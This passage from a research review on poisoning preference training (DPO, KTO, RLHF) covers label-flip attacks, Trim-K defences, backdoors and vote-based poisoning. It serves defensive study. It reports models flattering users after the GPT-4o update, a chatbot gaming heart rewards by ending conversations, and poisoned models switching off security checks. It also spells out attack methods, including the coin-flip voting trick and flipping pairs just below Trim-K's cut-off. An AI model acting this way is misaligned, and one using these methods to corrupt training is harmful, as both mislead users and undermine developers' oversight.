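On HH-RLHF, the attacks that used fewer flips were also weaker. With the smallest model, the original attack made answers 55% longer, while the version with 30% fewer flips made them 27% longer. In theory, the reduction should not weaken the attack, but the theory assumes frozen features and labels that can change by fractions. Comparing attacks of equal strength would give a fair estimate of the reduction in flips, which would probably be smaller.

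### Why lower β seems both safer and riskier

The lower bound has β in the denominator. Yang and colleagues note that a smaller β makes each flip weaker, so an attacker may need more flips to cancel a given *g*†. However, Pathmanathan and colleagues found that ordinary DPO was easier to poison at low β.

The conflict mostly disappears once *g*† is written out. It is a sum of DPO gradients, so it contains β too. Without any extra penalty on the weights, the bound becomes

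$$\frac{1}{2}\left\lVert \sum_i \sigma(-m_i)\,v_i\right\rVert,$$

where the *m<sub>i</sub>* are the clean pairs' margins at the attacker's target. The β outside the sum has cancelled, and what remains of its effect is inside the margins.

If every pair is the bleach pair, a lower β helps the attacker. DPO settles where the probability it gives the attacker's answer equals the share of flipped labels. To reach a log-ratio margin *h* of −40, a strong preference for the dangerous answer, the attacker must therefore flip a share σ(40β) of the labels. That is 98% at a β of 0.1 but only 69% at 0.02. If the attacker instead flips 80% of the labels, training ends at *h* = −14 with a β of 0.1 and at *h* = −69 with a β of 0.02.

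There are two exceptions. First, an attacker who only wants to weaken the safe preference, say to *h* = +20, needs to flip more labels at low β (40%, compared with 12% at high β), because clean labels also push the model further. Second, Yang and colleagues' analysis includes a separate penalty for moving the weights away from the reference model. That penalty does not shrink with β, so each flip is weaker relative to it at low β. Ordinary DPO for language models has no such penalty, so the experimental finding is the better guide.

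### Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K

In a second paper, Yang and colleagues use the constant shift for defence. They give each pair the score

$$s_i=\beta\lVert v_i\rVert,$$

which is the size of the shift that a flip would cause. Swapping the answers reverses *v<sub>i</sub>* without changing its length, so the attacker cannot change a pair's score by flipping its label. The developer can calculate every score before training, without clean labels or any idea of the attacker's aim.

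Trim-K removes the *K* pairs with the highest scores, where *K* is the largest number of flips the developer wants to guard against. Soft-Trim-K keeps these pairs but gives the pair ranked *r* a weight of exp(−(*K*+1−*r*)/τ). In the main tests, this weight rose from 0.09 for the highest score to almost 1 at the cut-off. Both methods reduce the influence of the pairs that would do the most damage if someone had flipped them, without trying to find the pairs that were flipped.

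The analysis splits the remaining error into two parts. Defence bias is the change that trimming would cause even if every label were correct, because the discarded pairs contained useful information. The surviving attack is the effect of flips among the pairs that remain. If *N* is the number of pairs and δ the highest score left after trimming, Trim-K's average gradient differs from that of clean DPO by at most

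$$\underbrace{\frac{K\delta+\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_{(j)}}{N}}_{\text{defence bias}}+\underbrace{\frac{K\delta}{N-K}}_{\text{surviving attack}},$$

where *s*<sub>(1)</sub>, *s*<sub>(2)</sub> and so on are the scores in descending order. The bound holds for every choice of up to *K* flips, including one by an attacker who knows the defence.

However, the bound does not show that trimming helps. With no defence, *K* flips can shift the average gradient by at most Σ*s*<sub>(*j*)</sub>/*N*, which is one of the terms in Trim-K's bound. If all scores are equal and *K* is 0.5% of the data, Trim-K's bound is about three times the limit for ordinary DPO. The actual bias is often well below its bound, so trimming can still work in practice. Yang and colleagues say that their guarantee does not rank methods.

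Dividing the gradient bound by the curvature of the loss also bounds the change in the trained model. Curvature measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from its minimum. Some versions of the defence add a penalty for moving away from the reference weights, which increases the curvature but also limits what the model can learn from clean labels.

### Tests with 30% of labels flipped

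Yang and colleagues tested the methods on 160,000 pairs from the Reddit-based data. A small frozen network supplied 384 features per answer, and training adjusted only the 384 weights on those features. The features were crude, and about 22% of pairs had a score of zero, probably because long prompts filled the text limit and cut off both answers.

They flipped 48,000 labels, or 30%, in three ways: at random, on the pairs with the highest scores (the top-impact attack), or with BMP-A. The target for BMP-A was a model as far from the reference model as the clean DPO model, but in the opposite direction. They describe the 30% rate as a severe stress test, not a realistic estimate. They measured each attack's effect as the KL divergence from the clean DPO model over 100 candidate answers to each test prompt.

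The experiments also included four existing robust methods: rDPO, Dr.DPO, and two designed for changes in the mix of data, WDPO and KLDPO.

| Method | Clean labels | Random flips | Top-impact attack | Targeted attack (BMP-A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
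| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr.DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |

*Divergence from the clean DPO model, from Yang and colleagues. Lower is better. For clean labels, the trimming methods used* K *= 0.*

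Trim-K cut the divergence under the top-impact attack from 0.155 to 0.018. The test favoured Trim-K, because the attacker flipped exactly the pairs that Trim-K removes and the defender knew the number of flips. The remaining 0.018 is entirely bias from the defence itself, since trimming the same pairs from clean data gave the same result.

The targeted attack is a fairer test, and here trimming alone did worse than no defence. Trimming removed only 42% of the flipped pairs, and the clean pairs it discarded had been reducing the attack's effect. Most of the improvement over ordinary DPO came from the penalty, which by itself cut the divergence from 0.289 to 0.1296. Adding Trim-K to the penalty reduced the divergence further to 0.1176, and adding Soft-Trim-K instead reduced it to 0.1232.

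The scores helped somewhat against the targeted attack. When Yang and colleagues removed the same number of pairs at random, again with the penalty, the divergence was 0.009 higher. With random flips or clean labels, removing pairs at random worked slightly better than using the scores.

The distances between the models' weights are less encouraging. The attacker's target was 40.3 from the clean model, and the reference model, exactly halfway between them, was about 20.2 from the clean model. After the targeted attack, Trim-K with the penalty ended 21.2 from the clean model, and Soft-Trim-K ended 21.5 from it. The defended models resisted the attack, but by this measure they were no closer to the clean model than if they had not been trained at all.

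### Smaller attacks and nonlinear models

The defences were less useful against smaller attacks. Yang and colleagues repeated the targeted attack on samples of 6,000 pairs from three data sets, using a simpler measure with two candidate answers per prompt. With 5% of labels flipped, adding the penalty raised the divergence to roughly double or more, for example from 0.015 to 0.030 on the Reddit-based data. With 20% flipped, Trim-K with the penalty halved the divergence on the Reddit-based data, from 0.076 to 0.038, but the penalty alone reduced it almost as much, to 0.040.

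BMP-A was also a weaker attack at 5%, where its flips left about two thirds of the target gradient uncancelled. Its selection rule ignores the sign of the match, so it can pick a flip that pushes in the wrong direction. A better attacker might do more damage with the same number of flips.

A developer would not know *K* either. In another test, with 20% of labels flipped, Yang and colleagues chose the *K* that brought the model closest to the clean one on held-out pairs. In 16 of the 18 cases without a penalty, the best choice was to trim nothing. With the penalty, the defences beat DPO at every *K* tried, including zero.

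The results were similar for a small nonlinear model with 272 trainable weights. With 30% of labels flipped, the divergence was 0.213 under DPO, 0.297 under Trim-K, 0.141 with the penalty alone and 0.115 with both. The scores change during training in a nonlinear model, and recalculating them every 500 steps lowered the divergence with both from 0.115 to 0.106. None of the proofs cover this model, and it is far simpler than a language model.

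### Emphasising surprise and discounting it

The comparison with existing methods is the closest published test of surprise-based weighting against deliberately chosen label flips, although it measures distance from the clean model rather than the attacker's success. KLDPO gives pairs with above-average loss extra weight, up to ten times the usual weight, while Dr.DPO gives such pairs less weight. At the setting used here, Dr.DPO's weights follow the same curve as the sigmoid loss, up to a common scale.

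Under the targeted attack, discounting surprising pairs gave a divergence of 1.066, nearly four times that of DPO, while emphasising them gave 0.107. This is the opposite of what we would expect if difficulty-adaptive training amplified poisoned feedback. Yang and colleagues explain that once a model has fitted the attacker's labels, the clean pairs that contradict them become the surprising ones. Dr.DPO then discounts those clean pairs, and the attack succeeds.

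KLDPO's low figure is weak evidence that emphasising surprising pairs is safe. The method was already 0.089 from the clean model when all labels were correct, and its result hardly changed from one attack to another. A model that had learned very little would show the same pattern. KLDPO's weights also rise steeply, reaching the maximum when a pair's loss is only 0.12 above average. Because every pair has the same loss at the start, such steep weights may keep the model near its starting point.

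Dr.DPO's failure is more informative because it shows that discounting surprising pairs can amplify an attack. The 30% poisoning rate is unrealistic for a whole data set but not for a single narrow topic.

An attacker who knows that a developer gives less weight to surprising pairs can also choose flips that are unsurprising from the start, such as flips of ambiguous pairs or of most of the labels on one topic.

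Trim-K's scores ignore labels and never change in the log-linear model, so neither approach would work against them in the same way. But an attacker can avoid the pairs that Trim-K removes. If the attacker flips the pairs ranked just below the cut-off, from *K* + 1 to 2*K*, Trim-K discards *K* clean pairs and keeps every flipped one. With 30% of labels flipped, the poisoning rate among the remaining pairs would rise to 43%. With 0.5% flipped, the rate would hardly change, so the defence would have little effect. The bound allows for this attack, but Yang and colleagues did not test it.

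### Would these defences stop a backdoor?

No published experiment appears to test Trim-K or Soft-Trim-K against a backdoor with a trigger. Yang and colleagues' measure might not detect one, since a backdoored model can behave almost exactly like the clean model on test prompts without the trigger. General benchmarks can also miss a backdoor. Both poisoned models trained with DPO in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* still improved on the benchmark for helpfulness and harmlessness.

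The guarantee is also weakest for backdoors, because no clean pairs oppose the attacker when the trigger is present. Suppose the triggered pairs are 0.5% of the data and their feature differences point in a direction that no other pair uses. They supply only 0.5% of the gradient, but the curvature in that direction is just as small because it comes entirely from them. Dividing the gradient by the curvature gives a large possible change in the model, however few poisoned pairs there are.

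Trim-K might still remove some of the poison. In the log-linear model, a pair's margin can't exceed its score multiplied by the distance the weights have moved, so the high-margin pairs in Pathmanathan and colleagues' strongest attack could not have very low scores. But with *K* set at 0.5% of the data, Trim-K would remove them only if their scores were in the top 0.5%. A larger *K* would remove more of them, but also more clear safety comparisons, including many that teach the model to refuse.

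Rules that discount surprising pairs do not depend on these scores, but they stop working once the model has learned the trigger.

The attack in *DPOison-VL* alters only the images and leaves both answers and their labels unchanged, so a limit on the number of flips offers no protection against it. *DPOison-VL* tested several defenses: geometric changes to the images, JPEG compression and three filters that look for unusual images. The geometric changes and compression sometimes forced the attacker to use more poison but did not protect reliably, and the filters did poorly at telling poisoned images from clean ones.

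## Feedback from users and annotators in deployed systems

In most of the experiments described so far, an attacker can swap labels in a finished data set. Yang and colleagues distinguish this from attacks on online training, where feedback arrives while the model is still learning. Deployed chatbots fall somewhere in between, because their developers train in rounds on feedback that keeps coming in. Few outsiders can edit the labels once they are stored.

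### Who can insert labels

A malicious annotator who writes prompts and labels answers can flip labels in the same way as the laboratory attacks. Annotators normally can't compute a pair's margin because they don't see the model's log-probabilities, but they may not need the margin to recognize a clear-cut pair, such as a warning about toxic gas and instructions for making it. However, they can't easily find the particular pairs that one model ranks most strongly, and targeting those pairs made the selected attack on DPO so efficient.

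Contributors to public data sets are better placed because they can write both answers and the label. If the developer starts from an open model, contributors can download it, train it on the same data and compute every margin. But the most influential pairs differ from model to model, so contributors have to guess which model the developer will use.

Users of a chatbot have the least control, because they can vote only on text that the model wrote. They can estimate how likely an answer is by asking the same question repeatedly, but an answer with a probability of 1 in 1,000 will probably not appear in 100 attempts. Users can therefore rarely give a thumbs-up to something the model almost never writes, which would be a very surprising label. They can easily give a good answer a thumbs-down, but that doesn't specify what the model should write instead.

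Honest users' votes are noisy too. *BlenderBot 3* (2022), which describes a chatbot that Meta opened to the public, reports that crowdworkers who rated the same messages as users agreed with 70% of the users' likes and 79% of their dislikes. User votes therefore contain at least as much ordinary disagreement as hired annotators' labels, and this disagreement can mask malicious votes.

### Planting false claims with votes

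In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested what an attacker could do with only prompts and votes. Their attacker wants a model to treat an invented animal called a wag as real. The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and, depending on the result, to state either that wags live in the African jungle or that no such species exists. The attacker gives a thumbs-up whenever the model makes the false statement.

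The coin flip gets around the restriction that users can vote only on what the model writes. If the model gives the false answer with probability π, the attacker can upvote it in a fraction π of attempts. In a simple choice between two answers, each upvote shifts the model toward that answer by an amount proportional to 1 − π, because an answer that is already certain cannot become more likely. The average shift per attempt is therefore proportional to π(1 − π), which is highest at 50% and about 25 times lower at 1%. With coin-flip prompts, GPT-5 produced the attacker's answer 43% of the time, and two 7B models did so 47% and 68% of the time.

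Hillel and colleagues simulated the votes. They mixed 200 poisoned examples with 1,800 ordinary ones and trained Zephyr, a 7B model, with KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single answers marked good or bad. Before training, the model chose the false claim in 5% of multiple-choice questions. Afterwards it did so in 51%, or in 65% when the attacker had added the question "What is a Wag?" to the coin-flip prompt. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed.

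The number of malicious votes mattered more than their share of the data. In a test with false financial news, adding 100 poisoned examples to 10,000 ordinary ones raised the rate at which the model chose false headlines from 34% to 73%. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ordinary feedback on other topics does little to counteract consistent malicious feedback on one topic. A large service might still weaken the attack by training on only some of its votes. If it collected 10 million votes and trained on a random 100,000, an attacker would have to cast about 10,000 votes to get 100 into the training set.

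The attack was much weaker when the model had to write its own answers. With up to 2,000 poisoned examples, it kept its original answers about wags and financial news. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it gave poisoned answers 16% of the time. Insecure code was easier to plant. After training with 200 poisoned examples, 60% of the model's solutions switched off a security check on web connections. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than accept a new fact.

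DPO also weakened the attack. With the same data, the rates were 11% for the multiple-choice questions about invented animals and 5% for the open-ended ones. The paper calls these effects comparable to KTO's, but 11% is far below KTO's 51%. An 11% rate leaves plenty of room for a difficulty-adaptive version of DPO to do worse, so this attack would be useful to include in the missing experiment.

However, the greater risk may come from rules that emphasise small margins, as with the attack that made answers longer, than from rules that favour surprising pairs. The coin-flip prompt makes a clear-cut comparison ambiguous because both answers are plausible and follow the prompt equally well. A reward model would probably score them close together, even though one is false.

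### Approval that changed a model without an attacker

In April 2025, honest user votes helped push GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, in a direction OpenAI did not want. An update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, concluded by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

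OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, along with fresher data and changes to memory. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift toward flattery. In a shorter statement earlier that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

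The episode does not show how many malicious votes it would take to poison ChatGPT. The shift came from a taste shared by many of the 500 million people who then used the service each week, whereas an attacker would have to outvote or avoid the honest majority. OpenAI also changed several things at once, and it did not publish a test of the votes' effect alone or say whether some votes had counted for more than others.

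OpenAI's release of a model that flattered users is better evidence about detection. The model did well in automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. A trial that relies on users' approval is unlikely to expose a fault that users approve of. Everyone could see the flattery once the model was public, which would not be true of a backdoor.

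In a more controlled test of user approval at Meta, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's messages would receive a heart from the user. It then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight this prediction had in training. In live tests, the version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the version trained with none. It also scored 16% lower on helpfulness and wrote "bye" in 2.8% of its messages, up from 0.7%. Users often left a heart at the end of a conversation, so the model had learned to end conversations.

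Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart, and Han and colleagues raised that share to 10% in the training data. Each message with a heart therefore counted about 110 times as much, relative to one without, as it would have in raw traffic. This reweighting follows a fixed rule that ignores difficulty, but it would give a heart sent maliciously the same boost.

Hearts also discouraged refusals, because users rarely reward a model for refusing. Filtering out such data with a simple safety classifier helped only slightly, so Han and colleagues did no major filtering, kept adversarial examples, and relied on a separate safety reward to balance them. Feedback from an attacker who wanted the chatbot to comply with harmful requests would thus shift training in the same direction as feedback from many honest users.

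### Repeated rounds of training

Developers often train a model, collect feedback on its new answers and train it again. If the current model becomes the new reference model, every implicit margin returns to zero. Suppose a poisoned pair ends the first round with a margin of +4, which gives it a DPO weight of only 0.018. If the pair is still in the data, its weight starts the second round at 0.5. With β at 0.1, each round could move the log-ratio another 40 in the attacker's favour. The reset also restores the weight of clean pairs, so the danger is greatest where few clean pairs oppose the attack.

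New feedback can also correct the model. If wags start to appear in ordinary answers, honest users can vote against them. Those votes would be surprising under the previous round's reward model, as the clean pairs were when Dr.DPO failed against the targeted attack. A rule that emphasises surprising pairs could therefore help the attacker in one round and the developer in the next. This correction depends on honest users encountering the planted behaviour, which they won't if it needs a secret trigger. The argument follows from the formulas and is not an experimental result.

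The best evidence on repeated rounds comes from *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026), whose experiments needed no false labels. Hahm et al. first trained a 7B Qwen model so that, when a prompt contained "can you", about half of its answers were good and mentioned "AI", while the rest were poor and didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked the model's answers by quality. Only the chosen answer mentioned AI in 41% of the resulting preference pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 0.1%. Training on these pairs with either DPO or PPO raised the share of answers that mentioned AI from 19% to nearly 100%.

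They then ran five rounds with PPO, each time adding pairs from the previous round's best model. The mentions spread just as fast in the second and third rounds, more slowly in the fourth and much less in the fifth. By then, both answers in most new pairs mentioned AI, so the labels no longer favoured the mentions. But answer quality also improved more slowly in the fifth round.

That recovery depended on Hahm and colleagues restarting each round from the original model, which did not yet mention AI in every answer. If a developer continued from the latest model instead, the habit would probably persist, because pairs in which both answers mention AI do little to train it away.

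Shorter rounds leave less time to notice a problem. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, says it turns billions of tokens of user interactions into reward signals and produces a new version of its model every five hours. According to Daily Dose of DS, an online course that covers the system, the signals include whether a user keeps a suggested edit, and each new version must pass a set of tests before release. OpenAI took about two days to conclude that its flattering model was a mistake. Cursor could produce nine or ten new versions in that time, and an attacker could check each one to see whether the attack was working.

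### Sending hard cases to people

Some systems let a language model label most pairs and ask people only about the hard ones. The RLTHF method of Xu and colleagues, mentioned earlier for its reversed labels, works roughly this way. Suppose a language model labels 95,000 pairs and 50 people split the 5,000 hardest equally. A malicious annotator would then control 100 labels, or 0.1% of the data, compared with 2% if the same 50 people had labelled everything.

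Each of those 100 labels probably counts for more, though, because it replaces the language model's judgment on a pair where that judgment was unreliable. The developer also can't easily discount a human label for contradicting the model, since human labels are meant to correct it. The annotator also gets a hint about the margins, because only hard pairs reach the queue.

Whoever assigns pairs to annotators can also influence the feedback, even if every annotator is honest. In *Feedback Gerrymandering*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) used people's past ratings of chatbot safety to predict who would call which answers unsafe, then assigned the answers to maximize "unsafe" ratings. Each person still rated three answers, and each answer still had three raters. In one split of the data, a model trained on these ratings flagged 72% of new answers as unsafe, compared with 16% under assignments that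 ignored past ratings. In another split, the figures were 5% and 0%, so the size of the effect is hard to predict. A system that sends hard cases to a few specialists could introduce a similar bias by accident.

### Checks on feedback and known attacks

Neither Meta's paper nor OpenAI's account describes weighting votes by difficulty or checking for coordinated voting. The companies may do one or both without disclosing it, since publishing the details of such checks would help attackers avoid them.

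Judging users instead of individual votes is one check that doesn't depend on margins. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained a small safety classifier on messages labelled by simulated users, half of them "trolls" who gave the wrong label 80% of the time. Without a filter, the classifier's error rate was 31%. Removing messages whose labels contradicted the model's predictions cut it to 19%. Also removing all messages from users who disagreed with the model too often cut it to 12%, compared with 8% for perfect removal.

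The filters did badly against trolls who wrote subtly unsafe messages and marked them all as safe. The error rate was 21% without a filter and 28% with the combined one. A filter that removed only whole users raised it to 38%, even though everything it removed came from trolls. An attacker could also spread 200 votes over 200 accounts, so a user-level filter would have only one vote per account to analyze.

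Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a case of someone poisoning a deployed language model's preference data. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, since backdoors are hard to notice and a developer might not announce one. Attackers have tried to poison other systems. Bursztein (2018) wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* that the most common kind of poisoning he saw in practice was trying to shift the line that classifiers draw between good and bad data.

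A more recent campaign targets language models, but through scraped web pages. *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reported that the organisers offer website owners links to faulty code. Owners can hide these links in their pages so that AI companies' crawlers collect the code. At the time, it was unclear how many sites would take part or how easily the companies could filter the code out.
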